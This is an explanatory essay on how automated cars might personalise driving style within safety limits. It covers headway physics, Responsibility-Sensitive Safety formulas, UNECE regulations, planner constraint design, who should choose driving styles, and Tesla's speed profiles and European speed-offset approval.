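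*Tradeoffs between safe/comfortable headways versus mobility-enhancing headways in an automated driving environment*, a pilot simulator study by Li, Chen and colleagues, suggests that cars could recover a little capacity by following slightly more closely than their drivers usually do. Drivers reported no discomfort when an automated car followed 5 to 9 per cent more closely than they did. For someone who keeps a 1.5-second headway, that is 0.08 to 0.14 seconds shorter, and if everybody in the lane did the same, flow at 30 m/s would rise by 5 to 9 per cent. The participants were all male students, and those who described themselves as cautious wanted to take over at longer headways than the others.

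In each simulation run in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026), 60 per cent of the vehicles kept one time gap and the rest were split equally between two others. Capacity was highest, at 1,773 vehicles an hour, when the 60 per cent used a gap of 1 second. Density at that point was 51 vehicles per kilometre, which implies an average speed of about 35 km/h, so this capacity is not comparable with the motorway ceilings above. The simulation supports the link between short gaps and higher capacity, but it does not show that short gaps are safe.

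Short gaps can also amplify braking waves. In a simple model, a car aims for a speed equal to its gap divided by its preferred headway, h, and approaches that speed with a lag of τ seconds:

τ × acceleration = gap / h − speed

Some ripples in speed grow from one car to the next if the headway h is less than twice the lag τ. With a lag of 0.8 seconds and a headway of 1 second, a ripple that repeats every nine seconds grows by 8 per cent per car, so a fluctuation of 1 m/s becomes 2.1 m/s after ten cars. With a headway of 2 seconds, the same fluctuation shrinks to about 0.03 m/s after ten cars. If half the cars keep each headway, no ripple is larger at the end of the line than at the start. A cautious rider therefore takes up more road but reduces speed fluctuations in the traffic behind. Cars that respond faster, or receive radio messages from the vehicles ahead, can follow more closely before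 ripples start to grow.

Close following also leaves less room for people who need to change lanes. The Federal Highway Administration calculates that at 104.6 km/h, a gap of 0.6 seconds is 17.4 metres, so a 6.1-metre car merging into it would have less than 5.7 metres at each end. With a gap of 1.1 seconds, it would have about 13 metres at each end. In the agency's simulated emergency, people following at 0.6 seconds crashed more often than people following at 1.1 seconds.

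The sorting procedure gives a weaker case for a maximum gap than for a minimum, because long gaps delay other drivers while short gaps risk collisions. In a lane that is already full, a rider who chooses a 2-second gap instead of a 1-second gap delays each car behind by about a second. In a lane carrying 1,000 vehicles an hour, one passes every 3.6 seconds on average, so the same choice usually delays nobody. A collision can injure someone badly at any traffic level. This difference supports a firm minimum gap for everyone, and at most a gentle request to close up when the road is busy.

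### A safety floor under the personal reward

The car can respect both the rider's taste and the minimum gap if the planner treats them separately:

choose the trajectory with the highest R_rider(trajectory)

among those where gap(t) ≥ minimum gap(t) at every moment t

The personal reward ranks only the trajectories that meet the floor. If the floor for steady following is a gap of 1.13 seconds, riders who prefer 1.5 or 2.4 seconds get the gap they want, and riders who prefer 0.8 or 1.0 get 1.13. A style slider or a spoken request can change the weights in R_rider, but not the floor.

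A simplified stopping-distance rule shows where such a number comes from. The vehicle ahead brakes as hard as the engineer assumes it can. The car behind travels at constant speed during its response time, then brakes until it stops. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

minimum gap = speed × response time + speed² / (2 × own braking) − (leader's speed)² / (2 × leader's braking)

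A car that is travelling at 30 m/s, responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² covers 15 metres before it starts braking and another 75 metres before it stops. If the car ahead is travelling at the same speed and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 56.25 metres, so the minimum gap is 33.75 metres, or 1.13 seconds. If the engineer instead assumes it brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in 64.3 metres, and the minimum gap falls to 25.7 metres, or 0.86 seconds.

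A rider who wants a headway of 1 second, which is 30 metres, can have it under the second assumption but not under the first. That headway is just enough if the leader brakes at 7.5 m/s². If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs only 3.75 metres more to stop in time, but it hits the stationary leader at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

The minimum gap also depends on the other assumptions. Raising the car's braking from 6 to 6.4 m/s² would permit the 1-second gap even behind a leader that brakes at 8 m/s². On a wet road where both vehicles lose a third of their braking, the minimum rises to 43 metres, or 1.44 seconds. The software therefore has to recalculate the minimum as conditions change, and a rider's preferred gap may not always be available.

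### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The simplified rule is a special case of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They describe it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, so they had a commercial interest in such a standard.

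Their formula for the minimum gap also accounts for the possibility that the car behind could be accelerating when the leader starts to brake. The worked example set that acceleration to zero. The table shows how the minimum gap at 30 m/s changes if the car can accelerate at 2 m/s² during its half-second response. The last row assumes the leader stops instantly.

| Assumed braking of the leader | Minimum gap, no acceleration | Minimum gap, accelerating at 2 m/s² |
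|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 25.7 m (0.86 s) | 31.0 m (1.03 s) |
| 8 m/s² | 33.75 m (1.13 s) | 39.1 m (1.30 s) |
| Unlimited | 90 m (3.0 s) | 95.3 m (3.18 s) |

With the full formula, the 1-second preference fails under both finite assumptions. A developer who advertises an "RSS-based" floor therefore tells the public very little until the parameters are known.

RSS also specifies what the car does when the gap becomes too short. On a single-lane road, it may accelerate no faster than the assumed rate during the response time. It must then brake at least as hard as assumed until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never runs into the one ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the car-following rule using a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step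 of a proof, and also finds no collisions.

Neither proof can establish how hard real vehicles brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high braking value makes the model safer but the driving extremely defensive, and that an unlimited value would prevent normal traffic flow. In the simplified example, an unlimited value would cut the lane's capacity to about 1,140 vehicles an hour. They argue that regulators should set these parameters because the values determine what all road users may assume about one another. They would allow different values for wet or icy roads, and for robotic cars, which usually respond faster than people.

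The model is designed to permit some assertive driving. One of its five basic rules is not to cut in recklessly, but a car doesn't have to wait for a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust, because waiting that long would block traffic in most places. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. On this reading, a rider's style can vary within the range of assertive driving that the society accepts.

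A floor can also change driving style in unintended ways. In the lorry example, the car starts 75 metres behind a lorry doing 25 m/s. At 30 m/s, the car needs a gap of 50.9 metres if the formula assumes the lorry brakes at 8 m/s² and leaves out acceleration. A car that brakes late has less than that after 4.8 seconds, so the floor rules out braking late. The car can still ease off early, which always leaves enough room, or pass, provided it leaves the lane in time and the floor covers only the gap ahead. Without the floor, riders with a risk weight between about −11 and −16 would have stayed behind the lorry, but with it their car overtakes.

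Applying the same formula to the car approaching in the passing lane would also rule out passing, because that car would be only 30 metres behind and the formula requires 33.75. The planner would then ease off early whatever the rider's weights. A developer should count how often a floor leaves only one manoeuvre, because personalisation has no effect in those situations.

### What UN regulations require

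The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle regulations for many countries. Two of these regulations affect adjustable driving style. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive by themselves within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises and remains responsible. The table gives the main rules for passenger cars in these versions.

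| | Regulation 157: the system drives | Regulation 171: the driver supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Gap up to 60 km/h | At least 1.0 s at 7 km/h, rising to 1.6 s at 60 km/h | No fixed minimum |
| Gap above 60 km/h | The national minimum | No fixed minimum |
| Information about the gap | – | Display the setting at all times, or notify the driver if it is under 2 s |
| Speed | National traffic rules | No default offset above the detected limit |
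| Lane changes | An approaching driver should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s² | No proposals that would knowingly make others brake unreasonably |

At 60 km/h, the simplified stopping-distance rule would allow a gap of 14 metres, or 0.85 seconds, if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². UNECE's Regulation 157 requires 26.7 metres, or 1.6 seconds. A rider who prefers 1.2 seconds could have it at that speed in a car they supervise, subject to national rules, but not in one that drives itself. The regulation also requires the system to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too closely. A manufacturer could not justify a 1-second gap by assuming that cars ahead brake at 7 m/s² if they can brake at 8.

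The lane-change rule sets a numerical limit on what a rider may impose on another driver. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s and another is approaching in the next lane at 36 m/s. If the system has not tracked that car for a full second beforehand, it has to assume that the other driver starts braking 1.4 seconds after the manoeuvre begins. By then the other car is 8.4 metres closer. It closes another 6 metres while braking at 3 m/s² to match the automated car's speed. The final gap must be at least the distance the automated car covers in one second, which is 30 metres, so the approaching car has to be at least 44.4 metres back when the manoeuvre begins.

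For a vehicle approaching at the same speed or slower, the minimum gap is the distance that vehicle covers in one second. In the lorry example this is 30 metres, so the rule would barely allow the overtaking that a stricter minimum rules out. The rider's readiness to overtake has some influence, but if a lane change is not urgent, the system should aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down at all. Regulators have since amended the text, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) lists an adopted proposal that limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles.

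UNECE's Regulation 171 lets the driver set a maximum speed. It appears to let them set it above the detected speed limit by hand, with a visual signal when the car exceeds that limit. When the car detects a new limit below the current maximum, it has to lower the maximum automatically. The driver may not store a default such as "always 10 km/h over". Most of the Porsche commuters sometimes set a speed above the limit, but a car approved under this regulation could not make that the default.

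Even choices about cabin comfort have legal limits. The same regulation sets a maximum of 3 m/s² for the sideways acceleration at which a passenger car must hold its lane, and 5 m/s³ for sideways jerk averaged over half a second. A rider who enjoys hard cornering can choose only from what the manufacturer offers within those limits. The regulation also requires the system to aim to keep appropriate distances from other road users, but it gives no figure for passing cyclists, so any specific minimum has to come from national law or the developer.

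National guidance on following gaps varies. According to Li and colleagues, Hong Kong, France and the Netherlands recommend 2 seconds, while Sweden uses 1 second as a lower, safety-critical threshold. At 30 m/s, those gaps are 60 and 30 metres. A car that treated these figures as minimums would have to override a rider's preference for 1.5 seconds in Hong Kong, France and the Netherlands but could accept it in Sweden, though a recommendation is not necessarily a legal minimum.

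UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UNECE forum had approved a broader regulation, for fully automated driving. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. According to a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers may therefore have to defend their own choice of floor, including the braking they assume, for every style they offer.

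### Hard limits and heavy penalties

An engineer can enforce a limit in the planner in two ways. A hard constraint removes every trajectory that breaks the limit, while a penalty keeps those trajectories but lowers their reward. The two methods usually give the same result in calm traffic, but they fail in different ways.

A penalty fails when a rider's preferences are strong enough to outweigh it. Suppose a rider's reward rises by 2 points for each second cut from the gap to the car ahead, and the penalty is 10 times the square of the number of seconds by which the gap falls below the minimum. The car then scores highest by following 0.1 seconds below the minimum, which is 3 metres too close at 30 m/s. If the learning program had tripled all of this rider's weights, the car would follow 9 metres too close. Because the scale of the weights is partly arbitrary, a fixed penalty protects the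 car ahead better from some riders than from others.

Making the penalty 100 times larger reduces the first shortfall to 3 centimetres. But if another car cuts in and leaves the gap 0.6 seconds too short, the penalty is 360 points. The planner will then brake as hard as it can to reduce that penalty, even with a lorry close behind, unless the penalty for being hit from behind is similarly large.

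A hard constraint handles the same cut-in badly. Suppose the floor is 33.75 metres and a car at the same speed moves in 15 metres ahead. The gap can't be restored immediately, so the planner has no trajectory that meets the constraint. The single-lane rule in RSS would have the car brake at 6 m/s² here after its response time, which could startle the driver behind. UNECE's Regulation 157 instead requires the system to restore the gap at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless it needs an emergency manoeuvre. The car could restore the gap in about nine seconds by slowing by 3 m/s at a gentle 1 m/s² and then speeding up again.

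Hard constraints also depend on accurate measurements. Riders who want short gaps will spend most of their time exactly at the minimum allowed gap. If the measured distance has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the true gap will be too short half the time. A margin of 1 metre reduces this to about 2 per cent. A constraint also covers only what the engineer wrote down. The threshold in *RESPOND* covered only the current risk, whereas a stopping-distance rule also allows for the vehicle ahead braking over the next few seconds.

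A developer can combine the two. If any trajectories meet the floor, the planner picks the one among them with the highest personal reward. If none do, it ignores the rider's preferences and uses an emergency reward that weighs the shortfall ahead against the danger behind. This reward should be the same for all riders, because the people it protects are mostly outside the car.

These limits don't apply when a rider takes over. Someone who wants a 0.8-second gap and gets 1.13 seconds may keep pressing the accelerator, and a learning program might treat each press as a request for a shorter gap. The program can store that preference, but the planner should still enforce the minimum gap. If many riders do this, the developer should check whether the minimum is too cautious, because a person following at 0.8 seconds with human reactions is more dangerous than the car would have been at 1.0 second.

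## Who decides between one reward and many

A developer can measure how much riders disagree about driving style, but someone still has to decide whether the car should have one style or several. The rider, the car's owner, its manufacturer, a fleet operator, a regulator and the public all have some claim to make that decision. They can also share it. For example, a regulator might set limits, the manufacturer might decide which styles to offer within them, and the rider might choose one for each trip.

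### The rider and the owner

The argument for letting the rider decide is that the rider feels every bend and every press of the brake, and that people won't use a car whose driving they dislike. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) make a similar argument about how a car should behave when it cannot avoid a crash. They expect people to accept automated cars more readily if they can choose the settings, and cite Millar's view that designers should reasonably try to leave such choices to the user.

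One objection to letting riders choose a driving style is that other people bear part of the risk. A defender of choice can reply that an automated car prevents crashes only if people use it. Suppose people driving themselves cause 20 crashes per 10 million kilometres, a gentle automated car causes 10 and a brisk one causes 12. If the car offers only the gentle style and riders use it for 60 per cent of their driving, the overall rate is 14. If it offers both styles and riders use it for 90 per cent of their driving, split evenly between the two, the rate falls to 11.9. With that even split, choice reduces crashes as long as riders use the car for more than two-thirds of their driving. But if the brisk style caused 22 crashes, the overall rate would be 16.4, and choice would increase crashes. The reply therefore depends on how risky the brisk style is and how many people would stop using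 a car that offered only the gentle one.

A vehicle may also carry several people. If one passenger gets carsick and three are in a hurry, the person who booked the trip has no special claim to decide how the car corners. For comfort, the car could follow the preference of whoever wants the gentlest ride, which delays the others by a few seconds. That rule works less well for speed, because one very cautious passenger could make everybody late.

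The owner pays for insurance and repairs but may not be in the car. A parent might want to cap the speed for a teenager, and a rental company for its customers. Owners can also have bad reasons for their choices, such as a delivery firm that gains from brisk driving while the rider feels the cornering. One solution is to let owners restrict the rider's options only in the cautious direction, so that the firm could lower the maximum speed but not remove the gentle setting.

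### One style from a manufacturer or fleet operator

Supporters of a single style argue that people outside the car can learn what to expect from it, that the developer has only one behaviour to test, and that one organisation is answerable for the result. Having one style can greatly reduce testing. A developer would need about 13,000 scenes per version to compare the collision rates of Fan and colleagues' planner heads. At that rate, five named styles would take 65,000 scenes, and the 81 combinations of four separate settings with three levels each would take more than a million.

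The drawback of a single reward is that it applies somebody's preferences to everyone. If engineers tune the car until it feels right to them, riders elsewhere get the engineers' taste. The manufacturer could address this by learning the style from a representative group and publishing the rule it used to combine their preferences. However, it sells cars to riders, not cyclists. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to lead producers to put passengers' safety first, at the expense of pedestrians. The same pressure could favour cars that push into gaps.

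A fleet operator has a better claim to decide than a manufacturer in one respect, because it runs the cars itself and is more likely to pay for their collisions. But it also has a reason to make them drive briskly, since shorter trips leave time for more customers. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, does not appear to offer passengers a choice of driving style. Passengers can switch to another company, but they have little influence where only one operates.

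This arrangement has the advantage of giving control and responsibility to the same organisation. If a person must supervise the car, the law usually holds that person responsible, which strengthens their claim to control its driving style.

### When every driver gains by being assertive

Letting drivers choose their own driving style can leave everybody worse off. Suppose two cars approach a point where two lanes merge. A gentle car leaves room, and an assertive one closes the gap to get ahead. In this invented example, higher numbers are better, and each cell gives driver A's result first.

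| | B is gentle | B is assertive |
|---|---|---|
| A is gentle | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is assertive | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is gentle, A gets 4 by being assertive and 3 by being gentle. If B is assertive, A gets 2 by being assertive and 1 by being gentle. A therefore does better by being assertive whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 2, although both would have got 3 by being gentle.

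The same thing happens among many cars. If a share p of all cars is assertive and cars meet at random, a gentle driver gets 3 − 2p on average and an assertive one 4 − 2p. A driver always gains 1 point by switching to assertive, but the average across all drivers is 3 − p, which falls from 3 to 2 as the assertive style spreads. A limit on assertiveness that applies to all cars could prevent this, but a single manufacturer cannot prevent it by making gentle cars, because its customers would do worse than everyone else's.

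The result changes if two assertive cars are likely to collide, so that each gets 0 instead of 2. A car then does better by being assertive only while fewer than half the other cars are. With free choice, half the cars end up assertive and everyone gets 2 on average, which is still less than the 3 they would get if all were gentle.

The table assumes that people want to be assertive. Most respondents in Florida Atlantic University's survey wanted a car that drove less aggressively than they did, so many riders might choose the gentle setting even if no rule required it. The argument also doesn't apply to choices that hardly affect other drivers, such as cornering. It supports shared limits on merging, speed and very short gaps, but not a single style for everything.

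### Mandatory settings and the ethical knob

Philosophers and lawyers have debated personal and mandatory settings mostly for crashes in which somebody will die whatever the car does. Gogoll and Müller favour a mandatory setting. According to Contissa and colleagues, the two argue that personal settings would lead to outcomes society does not want, and that a setting that minimises the risk of harm to people in traffic is in society's considered interest, even if the car must sometimes sacrifice its own driver to save more people.

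Contissa and colleagues also describe three online surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also seemed to oppose a law requiring cars that minimise deaths. This matches the payoff table, where each person wants others to be considerate. It is also a practical objection to a mandatory setting, because people might refuse to use cars that have it.

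Contissa and colleagues propose an "ethical knob" instead, which lets the passenger choose how much weight the car gives their own life. In the continuous version, the passenger's life has a weight of x and a third party's has 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of death and picks the action with the lower result. Suppose swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 70 per cent chance of killing a third party. With x = 0.6, swerving scores 0.30 and going straight scores 0.28, so the car goes straight. With equal weights, the scores are 0.25 and 0.35, so it swerves.

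Part of their case is legal. Many legal systems excuse people who harm others when that is the only way to escape a serious danger they did not cause. A passenger who sets the knob might be able to use this defence of necessity. It is doubtful that a programmer could, because the programmer is not in danger.

Contissa and colleagues accept limits on what the passenger can choose. If the passenger's life has a weight of x = 0.95 and the pedestrian's 0.05, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than accept a 10 per cent risk to the passenger, because 0.05 is less than 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. They doubt that the law would allow this and leave each legal system to set the threshold. They would also hold the manufacturer liable for a knob that permits illegal choices, and they expect selfish settings to lead to higher insurance premiums.

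Some of this applies to everyday driving. The knob works like the risk weight in a driving reward, and a legal threshold for selfishness resembles a safety floor. Insurers could charge more for settings that cause more claims, and they would have far more data about following gaps than about fatal dilemmas. But the defence of necessity does not apply, because a rider who follows at 0.8 seconds to save time is not escaping danger. A crash dilemma puts lives at risk on both sides, whereas a choice of driving style usually sets a rider's time or comfort against someone else's safety. The case for personal choice is weaker wherever a rider's time or comfort conflicts with other people's safety.

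The argument for a mandatory setting applies to driving style where the payoff table fits, but it has little bearing on cabin comfort. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* defends a third position, in which cars have no ethics settings. That option isn't available for everyday driving style, because a car on a busy road has to keep some gap. If nobody chooses the gap deliberately, the training data will determine it.

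### Asking the public

The case for a public decision is that everybody shares the road, so everybody should have a say, including people who will never ride in the car. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, show how this could work for crash dilemmas:

1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes, ideally a few dozen pairs each.
2. Use each person's answers to learn a model of their preferences.
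3. Combine these models into one that approximates everyone's preferences.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to predict how people would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, an average of 14 per person. The website has questions about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Option A "swap-dominates" option B if every ranking that places A above B has at least as much support as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. An option that swap-dominates all the others is an acceptable winner under all common voting rules. In their models, the option with the highest typical value always swap-dominates the others, because each option's value varies independently and by the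 same amount.

Disagreement about driving style can break that assumption. In the earlier case, 55 riders rank overtaking first and easing off second, and 45 rank easing off first and overtaking last. More riders hold the first ranking than hold the same ranking with overtaking and easing off swapped, and this difference favours overtaking. The same comparison for the second ranking favours easing off. Neither option therefore swap-dominates the other, and a majority vote and a Borda count pick different winners. The voting rules agree under the combined model only because it cannot represent two opposing groups like these.

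Critics have more basic objections. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that a popular choice is not necessarily ethical, and that a car could inherit the voters' prejudices. The designers could avoid one such prejudice by leaving race out of the questions, but that would itself be an ethical choice. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the use of these dilemmas as a benchmark for whether a machine decides ethically.

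Noothigattu and colleagues intend the final vote only for when every technical way of avoiding a dilemma has failed and the law does not resolve it. A car, by contrast, constantly chooses its following gap, usually from several safe and legal options. Their first two steps would still be useful, because modelling each person separately preserves disagreement that is lost when answers are pooled. A developer could ask people to judge the same overtaking manoeuvre as a rider, as the driver behind and as a cyclist, to see whether they accept it only as a rider, when they rely on other people to bear the risk.

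Short questions cannot convey everything that matters, such as how much a longer following gap reduces road capacity. A panel of randomly chosen citizens could hear evidence and discuss it before making a recommendation. However, the organiser could sway the panel by choosing which experts it hears, and a small panel may not include people with unusual needs, such as those who get carsick. A panel would be better suited to reviewing limits and defaults every few years than to tuning feature weights.

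### A menu and its default

A bounded menu lets riders choose among several driving styles within common limits. Its supporters reason that riders should have a choice because their differences mostly affect themselves, and that the limits are needed to protect people outside the car whatever the rider prefers. But whoever designs the menu has already made much of the decision by choosing which styles to offer, what each one changes and which is the default.

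The default can matter more than the options. Suppose a menu offers headways of 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 seconds to the 60 riders who want 1.2 and the 40 who want 2.4, and only one rider in five in each group ever changes the setting. A default of 1.8 seconds then gives an average headway of 1.78 seconds, while a default of 1.2 gives 1.30. At 30 m/s, the lower default shortens the average gap by 14 metres, although nobody's preferences have changed.

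Riders may keep the default because they don't know the setting exists or don't want to search for it, so a low rate of changes doesn't show that most riders like the default. To test this, the developer can offer the same menu with different defaults to randomly chosen groups. If each group mostly keeps the setting it started with, those settings reflect the default more than riders' preferences. The car could then ask new riders to choose after a few short rides, and use a gap well above the floor until they do.

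Bundling several habits into one named style also limits choice. If riders' preferences for speed and lane changes are as loosely linked as the habits of the Swedish motorway drivers, an option that combines low speed with few lane changes would suit many riders in one respect but not the other.

### Tesla's speed profiles in the United States

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and controls speed while a person watches the road and remains responsible. In the United States it has five modes, called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. They range from driving below the speed limit to exceeding it aggressively, according to the trade publication Just Auto. The mode also affects how often the car changes lanes and overtakes.

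A federal regulator had already made Tesla remove one driving style option. An earlier version of the software let drivers choose a profile in which the car could roll slowly through some stop signs. In 2022, after meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States and disabled the function with a software update. The law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, so they had no authority to choose otherwise.

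Tesla brought back its Mad Max driving mode in October 2025. Within a day, people had reported cars in this mode rolling past stop signs and driving more than 15 mph over the limit, according to Thubron's *Tesla brings back Mad Max Full Self-Driving mode that ignores speed limits*. These reports are allegations about particular drives and do not show how often the mode does this. *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, from the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, describes two federal investigations open in June 2026, one into the system running red lights and the other into its failure to warn drivers. Neither investigation is about the speed profiles, and an open investigation is not a finding that the system is defective.

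Tesla drivers can also no longer set their own speed cap, according to two articles that date the change differently. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* reports that in July 2026 Tesla removed a feature that let drivers cap how far the car could exceed the speed limit. The Chinese outlet IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* reports that Tesla removed the maximum-speed setting after releasing version 14 of the software in 2025. The articles may be describing different settings, or one date may be wrong.

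Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, called the maximum-speed setting an "anti pattern", a software term for a common but bad solution. According to IT之家, he stressed that Tesla is trying to fit FSD to each driver's preferences. If the car could learn how fast each person wants to go, a separate speed setting might be unnecessary. Some owners complain that Standard is too fast, and others that Mad Max sometimes drives below the speed limit. Owners also complain that the profiles change from one update to the next, which means a car's driving style can change even if the driver never changes the setting.

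The driver still pays the fine when a car speeds under its own control. In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, released a video of a Tesla driver they had stopped for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. He said the system had been driving, and they replied that he was still legally responsible. We have only his word that the system was engaged. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* also mentions a journalist who got a speeding ticket while using Standard mode, after the car had reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

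Since the driver is responsible for speeding, there is a strong case for restoring a separate speed cap. Tesla drivers can choose a slower profile or take over at any time, but choosing Sloth to stay within the limit also changes how the car overtakes and changes lanes, and a driver who has to keep correcting the speed gets less help from the system.

### The speed offset and Europe's regulators

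In Europe, Tesla offers a speed offset instead of the five profiles, a percentage by which the driver allows the car to exceed the detected speed limit. The Dutch vehicle authority approved the system in April 2026 with an offset of up to 50 per cent, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). The car may drive at the higher speed when it adapts to traffic, but it does not do so constantly. Traficom acknowledges that the offset also makes deliberate speeding possible.

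The agency gives two reasons for the feature. The car may misread a speed limit and go too slowly, and, according to Tesla, a car that keeps strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when other drivers don't. The second reason resembles the payoff table, because each car exceeds the limit because others do. The main argument for giving a regulator authority is that it can change the rule for every car at once. It can also act on behalf of people who will never buy the car.

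Those people have a good deal at stake. In a 30 km/h zone, a 50 per cent offset allows 45 km/h. If a car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², one doing 45 km/h would still be moving at 38 km/h at the point where one doing 30 would have stopped. With a 10 per cent offset, the car would start at 33 km/h and be moving at 16 km/h at that point.

European governments disagree about who should control this risk. Just Auto reports that Estonia had concerns about speeding but approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving because drivers remain responsible. According to Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’*, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that the EU reject the system until Tesla disables its ability to speed. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) makes the legal allegation in its title and calls for the rejection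 of two speed functions.

According to Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*, a Belgian pedestrian safety group found the car speeding on 55 per cent of the 30 km/h stretches it tested. This result comes from a campaign group rather than a regulator. To judge whether the system makes streets more dangerous, we would also need to know the offset the testers chose and how often ordinary drivers speed on the same stretches.

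In October 2026, the German transport minister announced an agreement with Tesla to cap the speed offset at 10 per cent. The Dutch authority approved the change on 3 November. Tesla had requested it, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the offset now returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car. A driver who wants to exceed the speed limit therefore has to choose to do so on every trip.

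The lower cap weakens the argument about misread limits. If the car reads 50 km/h where the limit is 80, a 50 per cent offset lets it reach 75, but a 10 per cent offset lets it reach only 55. The driver would still have to press the accelerator. The main remaining argument for an offset is keeping up with traffic, and Sweden wants no offset.

One problem with letting regulators decide is that outsiders may be unable to check their reasoning. The Dutch regulator RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. It also reports that nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. Even so, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one incident per 8 million kilometres. The Dutch data also combine all drivers, so they do not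 show whether those who choose a high offset are as safe as those who choose none. RDW requires monthly reports on the system instead of the usual annual ones, but it cannot publish everything because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information.

EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed that there are further requirements before then. If the vote succeeds, the Commission will have to adapt the general rules, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Other manufacturers could then use the same technology.

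The vote on one company's car could therefore set policy for every company. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that the committee meets in private and that outside groups have no formal way to ask questions or state their views. Confidential meetings can protect trade secrets, but regulators could still publish the proposed limits, the reasons for them and a summary of the safety data before a vote.

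### What a decision record should answer

Whoever decides can write down their reasons so that others can check them. The table lists five questions for such a record and applies them to Tesla's speed offset in Europe as of early December 2026.

| Question | What to record | Tesla's speed offset in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data? | Who took part, whether they were driving or riding, and who was missing | Tests by Tesla and the Dutch authority, with some details confidential |
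| Which rule? | How preferences and risks led to the chosen setting | A 10 per cent cap that Germany agreed with Tesla |
| Which default? | The starting value and how many people change it | Zero whenever the driver starts the car |
| Who may change it? | Separate limits for the rider, owner, manufacturer and regulator | The driver, up to the cap; Tesla changed the cap with the Dutch authority's approval |
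| Who can object? | A procedure open to people outside the car, with a deadline for replies | Member states can vote, but outside groups have no formal role |

If a car uses one shared reward, the first two answers matter most because riders cannot correct a bad average. If it uses personal rewards, the fourth answer needs more detail, including what the car may learn without asking and how a rider can undo it. Either way, the developer should update the record whenever a software update changes how a named style drives, even if the name stays the same.

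The car should also log its software version and the rider's settings. If a cyclist complains about a close pass, an investigator can then establish whether the rider chose that behaviour, the manufacturer set it as the default, or the car broke its own limit.
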